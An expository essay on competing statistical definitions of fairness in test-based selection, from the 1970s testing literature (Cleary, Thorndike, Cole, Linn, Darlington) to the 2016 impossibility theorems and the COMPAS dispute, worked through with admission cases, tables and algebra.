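Cole modeled Cases B to E on patterns that researchers had found in college data. In Case C the groups have the same averages and the same 50% base rate, but the correlation is 0.2 for the minority and 0.7 for the majority. In Cases D and E, 15.9% of the minority would succeed, against 50% of the majority. The test predicts better for the majority in Case D, where the correlation is 0.6 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority. In Case E these correlations are reversed.

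The next table shows how many of the 100 minority applicants are selected, calculated from Su's cutoffs. Majority applicants fill the remaining places. Equal selection rates would mean 20 in every column.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal risk | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thorndike | 20 | 13 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Cole | 20 | 16 | 27 | 17 | 10 |
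| Darlington, k = 0.5 | 46 | 20 | 41 | 5 | 3 |

In Case D, the regression and equal risk rules admit none of the minority's 100 applicants, though about 16 would succeed if admitted. The majority's cutoff is a test score 0.67 SDs above its average, which, with a correlation of 0.6, predicts a grade 0.4 SDs above the pass mark. The minority's average grade is one SD below the pass mark, so a minority applicant needs a predicted grade 1.4 SDs above the group's average to match. With a correlation of 0.4, that requires a test score 3.5 SDs above the group's average, which perhaps one person in 4,000 reaches.

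In Case E, the test predicts more accurately for the minority than for the majority, but the regression and equal risk rules still admit only two minority applicants because the difference in average grades remains.

Darlington's rule admits the most minority applicants in Cases A, B and C, but fewer than either Thorndike's or Cole's in Cases D and E. A fixed bonus of half an SD offsets only part of a one-SD gap in grades. The result also depends on how the regression is fitted. Cole computed Darlington's cutoffs from one equation fitted to both groups together, which forces the same slope on both. When Su gave each group its own regression line and kept the bonus the same, the number of minority applicants admitted fell from 41 to 26 in Case C and from 5 to 1 in Case D, but rose from 3 to 9 in Case E.

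### What happens when the groups trade places

It would be easy to conclude from these cases that Thorndike's and Cole's rules are a way of helping minorities. Cole tested this by exchanging the two groups' data, so that the 100 minority applicants now had the averages and correlations that had belonged to the 400 majority applicants, and the reverse. In Case A most of the rules still select 20% of each group. (Cole wrote that Darlington's would then select even more of the minority than before, but Su's table has the same 46%, and the arithmetic agrees with Su.) In the other cases the numbers of minority applicants selected are:

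| Rule | B reversed | C reversed | D reversed | E reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 46 | 39 | 74 | 67 |
| Equal risk | 46 | 41 | 72 | 68 |
| Thorndike | 29 | 20 | 44 | 44 |
| Cole | 24 | 14 | 24 | 34 |
| Darlington, k = 0.5 | 71 | 63 | 92 | 83 |

Now the regression and equal risk rules admit far more of the minority than Thorndike's or Cole's rules do, so the first two are unfair to the majority by Thorndike's and Cole's standards. Su reports that Petersen and Novick raised the same issue in 1974, using Japanese or Chinese Americans as the minority and white Americans as the majority. In that example, Thorndike's and Cole's rules would set the lower cutoff for white applicants.

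The oddest result is in the reversed Case C, where both groups have a 50% base rate, but under Cole's rule the college admits 14% of the minority and about 21% of the majority. The rates differ only because the test now predicts well for the minority, and under Cole's rule the college admits more of a group when the test predicts poorly for it.

Su tested how general this is in 81 more hypothetical situations. In all of them, 30% of the applicants belonged to the minority and the majority's correlation was 0.4. Thorndike's rule selected a larger share of the minority than of the majority only in the third of them where the minority had the higher base rate. Cole's rule did so in 24 of the 27 situations where the minority's correlation was 0.2, but in only 6 of the 27 where it was 0.6. So none of these rules consistently favors minorities. Even Darlington's, which is meant to, selected a smaller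 share of the minority than of the majority in Cases D and E.

### The cost in successes

A college that abandons the regression or equal risk rule admits fewer students who succeed. Cole found the loss modest. It was largest in her Cases C and D. The success rate of all those selected falls from .88 under equal risk to .81 under her rule in Case C, and from .81 to .75 in Case D. Recomputing Case C from its parameters gives a slightly smaller drop, from .87 to .82. In Case B the college loses about one success in a hundred.

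Cole thought losses of this size were acceptable unless the institution invested heavily in each person, but her cases don't show how large the losses can get. In one of Su's situations, 31% of the minority and 69% of the majority would succeed, the correlations are 0.2 and 0.4, and there are places for a fifth of the applicants. Of those selected, 85% succeed under equal risk, 79% under Thorndike's rule and 74% under Cole's.

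An overall rate is also a poor guide to how the minority applicants do, since most of the people selected come from the majority. In Case D, Cole's rule gives those who would succeed a 35% chance of selection in each group. The majority has 200 such applicants, so 70 get in, along with about 13 who will fail. The minority has about 16, so five or six get in, along with about 11 who will fail, or two thirds of the minority students admitted.

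That is uncomfortable for Cole, who warned that a quota might bring in many people who then fail. She would have to argue that five or six able minority applicants now get in, where none did before. But 11 majority applicants who would have succeeded lose their places. A college might find this reasonable if failing does students little harm, but it is harder to defend if students borrow heavily or give up a job to attend.

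### From invented applicants to real ones

Cole invented the populations in her cases and gave the college information that no real college has, though she called the cases realistic imitations of common selection situations. She also used a single pass mark, and some of the differences between the rules in her tables depend on where she set it. In Case B, moving the pass mark doesn't change the regression and equal risk cutoffs, but Thorndike's rule admits 19 of the 100 minority applicants when the pass mark is 1.5 and 7 when it is 3.33.

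Su also applied the rules to real applicants. In 1970 the City University of New York admitted every high school graduate who applied, but not all of them to its four-year colleges. Su had no record of individual applicants' race, so the comparison was between applicants from high schools where fewer than 10% of students were white and applicants from schools where more than 90% were. The predictors were two test scores, and success meant a first-year grade average of at least 2.0. The figures are rough because Su had to estimate rejected applicants' grades from those of admitted students and did not know which predictors the admissions office had used.

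One of the colleges had 55 applicants from the mostly nonwhite schools and 79 from the mostly white ones, and it admitted 91 of the 134. It admitted 84% of the applicants from the mostly nonwhite schools. With the same number of places, the regression and equal risk rules would have admitted 22% of them, Thorndike's rule 49% and Cole's 65%. Su estimated that 94% of the students admitted under the regression rule would have succeeded and 85% of those admitted under Cole's, compared with 80% of those the college actually chose. The rules differed at least as much on these applicants as in most of Cole's cases.

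Thorndike's rule had no solution at two of the other colleges. One of them had 241 applicants in the first group and 48 in the second (those from mostly white schools), and it admitted 239 people in total. Su estimated that about 39% of the first group and 69% of the second would succeed, so the rule required the first group's selection rate to be 56% of the second's. Even if the college admitted everyone in the second group, it could admit only about 135 people from the first, which would leave about 56 places empty.

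## Why can the definitions not all hold at once?

Cole's cases show that the rules disagree about particular applicants, but they don't rule out a better test or different cutoffs that would satisfy every rule at once. Thorndike thought this was impossible, writing in 1971 that fairness based on individuals' predicted outcomes and fairness based on the groups' distributions of outcomes "will always be in conflict" (quoted in Hutchinson and Mitchell). There are exceptions, and they help explain what causes the conflict.

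### How strongly may a fair test be related to group?

Cleary's definition concerns regression lines and Thorndike's concerns numbers of people selected, so they are hard to compare directly. In 1971 Darlington put them into a common form by treating group membership as one more variable, C, for "culture". C is 1 for members of the group with the better average outcome and 0 for members of the other group. The comparison then uses three correlations, each calculated across all applicants: r(CY) between group and outcome, r(XY) between score and outcome, and r(CX) between group and score. If we take the first two as given, each definition implies a value for r(CX).

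For Cleary's definition, measure scores and outcomes in SDs from their averages. The common regression line predicts an outcome of r(XY) × X, and the error is whatever remains, Y − r(XY) × X. If the errors average zero in each group, they have no correlation with C. The whole correlation between group and outcome must then run through the score:

r(CY) = r(XY) × r(CX), so r(CX) = r(CY) ÷ r(XY)

Darlington also considered the opposite line, which predicts the score from the outcome. If people who perform equally well get the same average score whichever group they belong to, the same steps with X and Y exchanged give r(CX) = r(CY) × r(XY). Cole noted in 1973 that her own definition satisfies this condition. In Darlington's causal picture, ability affects the score and group should have no further effect. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt objected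 to this because later college grades only stand in for ability and can't have caused an entrance score.

Darlington expressed Thorndike's definition as r(CX) = r(CY), which means the groups differ as much on the test as on the outcome. His last condition required r(CX) to be zero.

Suppose r(CY) is 0.2 and r(XY) is 0.5. The last column of the table gives each answer as a gap between the groups' average scores, assuming two groups of equal size and a test with a standard deviation of 10 within each group.

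| Condition | Required r(CX) | Value here | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (Cleary) | r(CY) ÷ r(XY) | 0.4 | 8.7 points |
| Constant ratio (Thorndike) | r(CY) | 0.2 | 4.1 points |
| Conditional probability (Cole) | r(CY) × r(XY) | 0.1 | 2.0 points |
| No correlation with group | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

A test has only one gap in average scores, so it can meet at most one of these conditions. Darlington drew a graph of the required r(CX) for tests of every accuracy, keeping r(CY) at 0.2. His formulas give these points on it:

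| r(XY) | Regression | Constant ratio | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no solution | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The regression condition has no solution when r(XY) is 0.1, because r(CX) would have to be 2 and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Such a test predicts outcomes less well than group membership does, so a common regression line always leaves some of the difference between the groups unexplained. When r(XY) is 0.2, the condition can be met only if everyone in a group gets the same score.

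The three columns match only when prediction is perfect or the groups do not differ in outcome. Setting any two of the conditions equal shows why. The regression and constant ratio conditions agree only if r(CY) = r(CY) × r(XY), which means that r(CY) is 0 or r(XY) is 1. The other pairs give the same result, as long as the test predicts in the right direction. Even when prediction is perfect, the fourth condition still requires a correlation of 0 when the others require 0.2.

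As the test becomes a weaker predictor, the regression condition requires a larger difference in test scores between the groups, while Cole's requires a smaller one. The correlation required by Thorndike's condition is the geometric mean of the other two. Darlington called it a compromise and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell generalize the three conditions as r(CX) = r(CY) × r(XY)^λ, where λ is −1 for the regression condition, 0 for Thorndike's and 1 for Cole's. Setting λ to 0.5 would require r(CX) to be about 0.14 in the example, but there is no algebraic reason to choose 0.5 over any other value.

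Hutchinson and Mitchell also write that errors in predicting the outcome from the score are unrelated to group only under Cole's condition. This seems to be a slip. By the derivation above, those errors are unrelated to group under the regression condition, while Cole's condition makes errors in predicting the *score* from the *outcome* unrelated to group.

### What the correlations leave out

Darlington proved a result about correlations. It relies on joint normality, so it applies only partly to the named definitions. With two groups, the group variable has only two values and cannot be normal, so the result applies at best approximately.

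Some of this holds even without normality. If the same straight line gives the average outcome at every score in both groups, the test meets the regression condition, whatever the distributions look like. But a test can meet that condition without the groups sharing a line. In Cole's Case C, the groups had the same averages and spreads, so group was uncorrelated with both score and outcome, and the test met all four of Darlington's conditions. Yet the two regression lines had different slopes, and the rules admitted from 0 to 41 minority applicants.

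A test can also satisfy Thorndike's definition while violating the correlational version of it, r(CX) = r(CY). Groups A and B differ by one SD in scores and by half an SD in grades. The single cutoff of 50 satisfied his ratio when the pass mark was 3.33, but the test violates the correlational version at any pass mark.

The mismatch is smaller for Cole's definition, but harder to see. Suppose that grades in two groups are half an SD apart, that the correlation between score and grade is 0.5, and that people with equal grades get the same distribution of scores in both groups. Average scores are then a quarter of an SD apart, say 50 and 47.5. Suppose also that the college uses a cutoff of 50 for both groups and sets the pass mark at the higher group's average grade. People with equal grades then have the same chance of selection in either group, but the college selects 67% of those who would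 succeed in the higher group and 64% in the lower.

*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) explains how a test that measures ability equally well in two groups can still wrongly reject a larger share of able applicants from one of them. The paper defines success as ability above some threshold. In a simplified example, all applicants are able enough to succeed, but some have a lower level of ability and some a higher level. In both groups, the test wrongly rejects 16% of those at the lower level and 2% of those at the higher level. It therefore wrongly rejects 13% of a group with 80% of its applicants at the lower level, but only 5% of a group with 20% at that level. The first group has a higher rate because more of its able applicants are close to the threshold, where the test makes most of its mistakes.

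Borsboom and colleagues proved that, under the normal model with equal spreads, a single cutoff selects a larger share of the suitable applicants in the higher-scoring group, and a larger share of those selected from that group are suitable. The other two rates are higher in the lower-scoring group, where unsuitable applicants are more often rejected and rejected applicants are more often unsuitable. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) later corrected and generalized these results. The equal-spread result still holds, since it follows directly from how far each group's members are from the threshold.

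Darlington's algebra shows that if groups differ in outcome and prediction is imperfect, a single test's scores can meet at most one of his conditions. It does not cover what a college could achieve by giving each group its own cutoff.

### A relation between three of the rules

Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's conditions all use the same three counts from each group: how many people the college selects, how many would succeed, and how many are in both categories. In the first four-cell table, the college selected 40 of 100 applicants, 50 would have succeeded, and 30 were in both categories. Thorndike's ratio is therefore 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Cole's condition looks at 30 ÷ 50 and Linn's at 30 ÷ 40. Dividing Cole's figure by Linn's cancels the 30 and leaves 40 ÷ 50 again. For any group, then:

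selection rate ÷ base rate = P(selected | would succeed) ÷ P(success | selected)

This relation follows from counting alone, so it requires no normal distributions or cutoffs. It also holds in the FAA's simulations, reported in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, which inverts Thorndike's ratio. In the large samples where the selection rate was below the success rate, an average of 84% of those selected succeeded, and about 70% of those who succeeded had been selected. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.19, which matches the report's value for Thorndike's ratio.

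Any two of the three rules therefore imply the third. If two groups match on Cole's figure and on Linn's, they must match on Thorndike's ratio. So a college that satisfies Thorndike's rule must either satisfy both of the others or violate both. For example, Thorndike's cutoffs of 50 for group A and 45 for group B make each group's selection rate equal to its base rate. In group A, the college selects 67% of those who would succeed, and 67% of those it selects succeed. In group B, both figures are 53%, so the college violates Cole's rule and Linn's by the same proportion.

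The identity does not prevent all three rules from holding together, even when base rates differ. Suppose the base rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and that in both groups the college selects 60% of those who would succeed and 60% of those it selects succeed. With 100 applicants in each group, the counts are:

| | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, would succeed | 18 | 30 |
| Selected, would fail | 12 | 20 |
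| Rejected, would succeed | 12 | 20 |
| Rejected, would fail | 58 | 30 |

The selection rates are 30% and 50%, the same as the base rates, so Thorndike's rule holds too. Different base rates therefore do not make these three rules contradictory as a matter of logic. (Applicants who would fail have a 17% chance of selection in one group and 40% in the other, a kind of difference that became central to the 2016 theorems about algorithms.)

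But a real test is unlikely to produce this table, because it would have to predict much better in the lower group, and by a specific amount. Under the normal model, the correlation between test and outcome would have to be about 0.64 in the lower group and 0.31 in the higher group.

The conflict returns because a college has too few free choices to guarantee that two fairness rules both hold. If it sets one cutoff for each of two groups, it chooses two numbers. When the number of places is fixed, setting one cutoff determines the other, as in the equation Cole used to fill 100 places. Meeting one fairness rule then generally settles the remaining choice, so a second rule can hold only if the groups happen to have suitable averages, spreads and correlations.

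If prediction is equally good in both groups, the normal model rules out even this coincidence, unless the base rates are equal. The following figures are for a correlation of 0.5, with each group's selection rate set equal to its base rate so that Thorndike's rule holds:

| Base rate and selection rate | Selected share of those who would succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 31% | 53% |
| 16% | 39% |

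If selection were by lottery, applicants who would succeed would have the same chance of selection as everyone else, so their chance would fall from 50% to 16% along with the selection rate. With a perfect test, their chance would be 100% in every row. An imperfect test is between the two, so their chance still falls, but by less. Satisfying Thorndike's rule therefore gives able applicants from the lower group a smaller chance of selection, which violates Cole's rule and, by the identity, Linn's too.

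The same happens when the ratio of selection rate to base rate is not 1. In Case B, where there were fewer places than applicants who would succeed, Thorndike's cutoffs give able applicants a 27% chance of selection in the minority and 33% in the majority. Of those selected, 63% succeed in the minority and 77% in the majority.

A college could satisfy all three rules if it stopped using a single cutoff within each group. Suppose the correlation is 0.64 in both groups and the base rates are again 0.3 and 0.5. If each group's selection rate equals its base rate, the college selects 60% of those who would succeed in the group with the lower base rate and 72% in the group with the higher one. It could bring the higher group down to 60% by deciding slightly more than half of that group's applications by lottery. But in every 100 applicants from the higher group, about six who would have succeeded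 would lose their places to people who would fail, and nobody in the lower group would benefit.

The regression and equal risk rules don't appear in the identity, but Borsboom and colleagues' result shows how these rules conflict with the others. Borsboom and colleagues point out that part of the result, with suitable substitutions, gives a finding from the 1970s that if one regression line fits both groups and the spreads are equal, a single cutoff violates Linn's condition, as it did with groups A and B. The single cutoff violates Cole's condition for a similar reason, because members of the higher group who would succeed tend to have outcomes further above the pass mark, so the college rejects fewer of them.

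### Turning each rule around

Petersen and Novick's objection, that one could just as well compare rejections and failures, creates a conflict even if a college considers only one rule. Each of the three rules based on the four-cell table has a converse of this kind:

| Rule | Compares across groups | Its converse compares |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio | selection rate ÷ base rate | rejection rate ÷ failure rate |
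| Conditional probability | chance of selection for those who would succeed | chance of rejection for those who would fail |
| Equal probability | success rate of those selected | failure rate of those rejected |

Petersen and Novick showed that a rule and its converse usually lead to different cutoffs.

For Thorndike's rule, the proof takes one line. Let b be a group's base rate, and let the college select k × b of the group, with the same k in every group as the rule requires. The converse compares

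(1 − k × b) ÷ (1 − b) = k + (1 − k) ÷ (1 − b)

The right-hand side depends on b unless k is 1. So if base rates differ, the rule and its converse agree only when each group's selection rate equals its base rate. This result doesn't depend on how well the test predicts.

If the number of places is fixed, k is the number of places divided by the number of applicants who would succeed. With 100 applicants in each group and base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, 80 people would succeed. The numbers selected from the higher and lower groups, to the nearest whole person, are:

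| Places | Constant ratio | Its converse |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 and 15 | 33 and 7 |
| 80 | 50 and 30 | 50 and 30 |
| 120 | 75 and 45 | 67 and 53 |

The converse gives the lower group fewer places than Thorndike's rule does when places are scarce, and more when they are plentiful. It can also be impossible to satisfy. In Case B, the college would have to reject about 103 minority applicants, but only 100 applied.

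Cahan and Gamliel (2006), in *Definition and Measurement of Selection Bias*, trace the inconsistency to Thorndike's use of ratios. The share rejected is 1 minus the share selected, and subtracting from 1 preserves the size of differences but not ratios. They therefore propose requiring the selection rate minus the base rate to be the same in every group. With 40 places in the example above, the college would select 30 people from the higher group and 10 from the lower. Both selection rates would be 20 points below the base rates, and both rejection rates 20 points above the failure rates, so the rule and its converse would both hold.

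However, this repair changes who gets in. In Case B the college would admit about 5 minority applicants under the constant difference rule, compared with 13 under Thorndike's. The regression rule, which Thorndike wanted to replace, would admit almost the same number as the constant difference rule.

Cole's rule also conflicts with its converse, which gives applicants who would fail the same chance of rejection in every group. For the poorly predicted group C, Cole's rule set a cutoff of about 59 and selected 19%. With group A as the reference, the converse would set a cutoff between 62 and 63 and select about 11%.

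The converse of Linn's condition fails more severely for groups A and B. With group A's cutoff at 50, 67% of its rejected applicants would fail. But 69% of all group B's applicants would fail, and rejecting those with the lowest scores makes the failure rate among the rejected even higher, so no cutoff for group B can bring it down to 67%.

The regression and equal risk definitions do not have this problem. If applicants with a given score have a 60% chance of success in both groups, they have a 40% chance of failure in both groups. Liu and Dorans, in their chapter in Dorans and Cook, attribute the contradictions among the other rules largely to those rules' reliance on the four-cell table, which reduces each applicant's score to a decision to select or reject.

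Petersen and Novick concluded that the ideas of culture-fairness and group parity were "neither useful nor tenable". Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who claims that equal treatment of groups simply means following one of the three rules, because it is then hard to explain why the rule should apply to selection but not to rejection. But a person can consistently accept a rule and reject its converse. Cole, for example, thought that applicants who can do the work have a special claim to an equal chance of being selected, which does not commit her to equal chances of rejection for those who would fail.

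### An error in the argument

Petersen and Novick also considered imposing a rule and its converse together. In one such combination, people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group, and people who would fail have the same chance of rejection in every group. They did not recommend it, because they thought it required unusual circumstances, including equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it does not require equal base rates.

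Both requirements can hold even when the base rates differ. In a counterexample with the same base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and 100 applicants per group, the college selects 60% of those who would succeed and rejects 80% of those who would fail in each group. In the group with the lower base rate, it selects 18 of the 30 who would succeed and 14 of the 70 who would fail. In the other group, it selects 30 of the 50 who would succeed and 10 of the 50 who would fail.

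An ordinary test could produce these counts. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.6 in both groups and a separate cutoff for each would give them to the nearest person. But the college needs a suitable number of places to meet both requirements, in this case 72. With 40 places, it would generally have to give up one of the two requirements.

Linn's condition and its converse can also hold together when base rates differ. If, in both groups, 70% of those selected succeed and 80% of those rejected would fail, a group with a base rate of 50% has a selection rate of 60%, and a group with a base rate of 30% has a selection rate of 20%.

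But correcting the error doesn't reconcile the original rules. In the example with 72 places, 56% of those selected from the lower group succeed, compared with 75% from the higher group, which violates Linn's condition. Thorndike's ratios also differ, at 1.07 and 0.8.

### Which pairs conflict?

Even when a test predicts perfectly, some of the definitions can still conflict if places are scarce. If there are no more places than people who would succeed, the college can fill every place with someone who will succeed. Linn's condition then holds, and Thorndike's and Cole's rules become identical. But the regression rule still admits the applicants with the highest outcomes first. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for 40 places, and the test predicts their grades perfectly. The regression rule admits 27 from group A and 13 from group B, while Thorndike's and Cole's rules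 admit 25 and 15. Darlington's conditions still coincide because they describe the test's correlations and don't depend on how the college fills its places.

The table covers the usual case, in which the test predicts imperfectly, each group has one cutoff and the number of places is fixed. "Equally good prediction" means the correlation between scores and outcomes, and the spread of each, are the same in both groups.

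| Pair | When they conflict | When they can hold together |
|---|---|---|
| Regression and equal risk | Outcomes scatter more widely around the line in one group | Equal scatter, or a predicted outcome at the cutoff that equals the pass mark |
| Regression or equal risk, with constant ratio | Generally, if base rates or quality of prediction differ | Equal base rates and equally good prediction, or a pass mark that happens to make the ratios match |
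| Regression or equal risk, with conditional probability or equal probability | Always, if base rates differ and prediction is equally good | Equal base rates and equally good prediction, or differences in prediction that happen to offset the difference in base rates |
| Any two of constant ratio, conditional probability and equal probability | Always, if base rates differ and prediction is equally good | Equal base rates and equally good prediction, or prediction that is better in the lower group by the right amount |
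| Equal selection rates and constant ratio | Always, if base rates differ | Equal base rates |
| Constant ratio and its converse | Always, if base rates differ and places do not equal the number who would succeed | Equal base rates, or as many places as people who would succeed |
| Conditional probability or equal probability, each with its own converse | Generally, if base rates or quality of prediction differ | Equal base rates and equally good prediction, or a suitable number of places for the groups' particular distributions |
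| Regression or equal risk, each with its own converse | Never | Always |

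## Are the 2016 impossibility theorems about algorithms the same result?

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, was biased against Black defendants. The company Northpointe developed COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated Black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants.

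Northpointe replied that about the same share of high-risk defendants reoffended in each group. Flores and colleagues, who also defended the score, argued that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked both claims against ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. Both held up, at least for cutoffs of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale. ProPublica's complaint also held up, even when the cutoff changed.

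Both arguments correspond to older definitions. A high score is bad for the person who gets it, so a low rating is equivalent to selection, and not reoffending is equivalent to success. In these terms, ProPublica's main complaint was that people who would succeed had unequal chances of selection, which violates Cole's definition. Northpointe compared failure rates among the people rejected, which is the converse of Linn's condition.

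### Calibration and balance

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no score can generally give both sides what they wanted. They considered scores that state a probability, such as 0.3 for a 30% chance of success, and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 succeed, and likewise for every other score.
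- Balance for the positive class: people who would succeed have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who would fail have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof needs one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who would fail, and y the average score of those who would succeed. The group's overall average score is (1 − p) × x + p × y. Calibration makes this average equal to the base rate, because at every score the share who succeed equals the score. So

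(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the two equations are 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who would fail scores 0 and everyone who would succeed scores 1. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same solution.

If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. But the only solution that is always available gives every applicant the base rate as a score, which doesn't help a college choose among them. In Cole's Case C, half of each group would succeed, but the test had a correlation of 0.7 with outcomes in the majority and 0.2 in the minority. If the college scores applicants by their chance of success given the test, those who would succeed have an average score of about 0.66 in the majority and 0.51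 in the minority. To satisfy the balance conditions, the college would have to ignore much of what it knows about majority applicants.

### Chouldechova's identity

Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions concern average scores, while ProPublica and Northpointe mostly argued about people on either side of a cutoff. For that case, Chouldechova used three rates from the four-cell table. In college admission, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants who would fail who are selected, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of applicants who would succeed who are rejected. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected applicants who succeed.

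Suppose 100 people apply. Then 100 × p of them would succeed, and the college selects a fraction 1 − FNR of these. For each selected applicant who succeeds, (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV selected applicants fail. Multiplying these quantities gives the number of selected applicants who would fail. Dividing that by 100 × (1 − p), the number of all applicants who would fail, gives

FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

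If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor on the right side of the equation differs, so their false positive rates generally have to differ.

The earlier table with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 is an example. In both groups the college selected 60% of those who would succeed, and 60% of those it selected succeeded. The identity gives:

- Lower group: (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.17
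- Higher group: (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40

Both figures match the counts in that table.

A "positive" is now a high-risk rating, so p is the share of defendants who reoffend. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to 2 because the false negative rates also differed.

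The identity that connects Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's conditions is no harder to derive, but those three conditions can all hold with unequal base rates, as they do in this example. Replacing Thorndike's ratio with the converse of Cole's rule makes the three conditions almost impossible to satisfy together. Cole's rule and its converse can hold together, so adding Linn's condition creates the conflict.

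I say "almost" because there is an exception besides equal base rates and perfect prediction. 

Suppose the college selects 60% of those who would succeed in each group and nobody who would fail. All three conditions hold, even though the college rejects 40% of the applicants who would succeed. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it also covers the rejected applicants, and 15% of those in the lower group would succeed, compared with 29% in the higher group.

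### Can a calibrated score have equal error rates?

The 2016 results are often summarized a little too strongly, as showing that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible, though the error rates do differ for an ordinary calibrated score with a single cutoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate at every shared cutoff.

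But a college can construct a score that avoids this. In the earlier example with 72 places, it selected 60% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would fail in each group. In the lower group, 56% of those selected and 18% of those rejected would succeed. In the higher group, the figures are 75% and 33%. Suppose the college uses these four percentages as the applicants' scores and selects everyone above 50%. The score is calibrated, the cutoff is the same for everyone, and the error rates are equal in both groups.

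This doesn't contradict either theorem. The average scores of those who would succeed still differ between the groups (0.41 and 0.58), and so do the PPVs. The construction uses group membership to set the scores and discards any finer differences between applicants. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 the conditions under which calibrated scores can also give equal error rates.

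### Matching the old definitions to the new

Machine learning researchers now sort most group fairness definitions into three categories. Independence means scores or decisions are unrelated to group. Separation means scores or decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency means the outcome is unrelated to group among people with the same score or decision. The table builds on Hutchinson and Mitchell's comparison of old and new definitions.

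| Older definition | Newer name | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Guion | Individual fairness (treat similar people similarly) | Special case, where "similar" means an equal chance of success |
| Regression (Cleary) | Sufficiency, for scores | Same under joint normality |
| Equal risk (Einhorn and Bass) | Sufficiency, for scores | Only at the cutoff |
| Constant ratio (Thorndike) | None | |
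| Conditional probability (Cole) | Equality of opportunity | Same |
| Cole's rule with its converse | Equalized odds, or separation for decisions | Same |
| Equal probability (Linn) | Predictive parity | Same |
| Linn's rule with its converse | Sufficiency, for decisions | Same |
| No correlation between score and group (Darlington) | Independence, for scores | Same under joint normality, otherwise weaker |

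Hutchinson and Mitchell's text contradicts their table in two places, and the table is correct according to the definitions. The text calls equalized odds "sufficiency" at one point, but it is separation. It also pairs Darlington's version of Thorndike's condition with independence, but that version requires the score to correlate with group as strongly as the outcome does, so the score can be independent of group only when the outcome is uncorrelated with group.

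Whether Cleary's definition matches sufficiency depends on the kind of outcome. Her definition compares average outcomes at each score, while sufficiency compares the whole distribution. Two groups can have the same average grade at every score while one group's grades vary more widely, which satisfies Cleary's definition but violates sufficiency. This can't happen if score, outcome and group are jointly normal, because the grades then vary equally in both groups. With a yes-or-no outcome such as reoffending, the two definitions are equivalent, because the average is the share of people who reoffend, and that share determines the whole distribution. Chouldechova notes that testers already described a well-calibrated score as free from predictive bias.

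Thorndike's rule and calibration are different requirements, though they are easy to confuse. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Thorndike's rule with a ratio of 1 also requires this if we treat selection as a score of 1 and rejection as a score of 0, because the average score is then the selection rate. But calibration also requires the success rate among people with each score to equal that score, so a calibrated score made up only of 0s and 1s would have to predict every outcome correctly.

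The examples show that neither condition implies the other. A lottery can satisfy Thorndike's rule without predicting anything about individuals. In groups A and B, equal test scores meant equal chances of success, yet the single cutoff of 50 gave Thorndike ratios of 1 and about 0.5. Hutchinson and Mitchell are therefore right to give Thorndike's rule no direct counterpart, though they mention related techniques, such as adjusting a classifier so that it predicts each class in its expected proportion.

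### What changed between 1976 and 2016

Most of the conflicts in the testing literature depended on some restriction. Darlington's conditions concerned correlations, and the proofs about cutoffs assumed the normal model or a fixed number of places. In the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, the college can use any number of scores, treat the groups differently and assign scores partly at random, but it still can't meet the three conditions. The theorem holds whether an algorithm or a panel of admissions officers produces the scores.

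The newer work also deals with scores directly, before anyone sets a cutoff. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that when base rates differ, any two of independence, separation and sufficiency conflict, except when scores are useless or perfect. Independence and sufficiency conflict because two groups with the same distribution of scores, and the same chance of success at each score, must have the same base rate.

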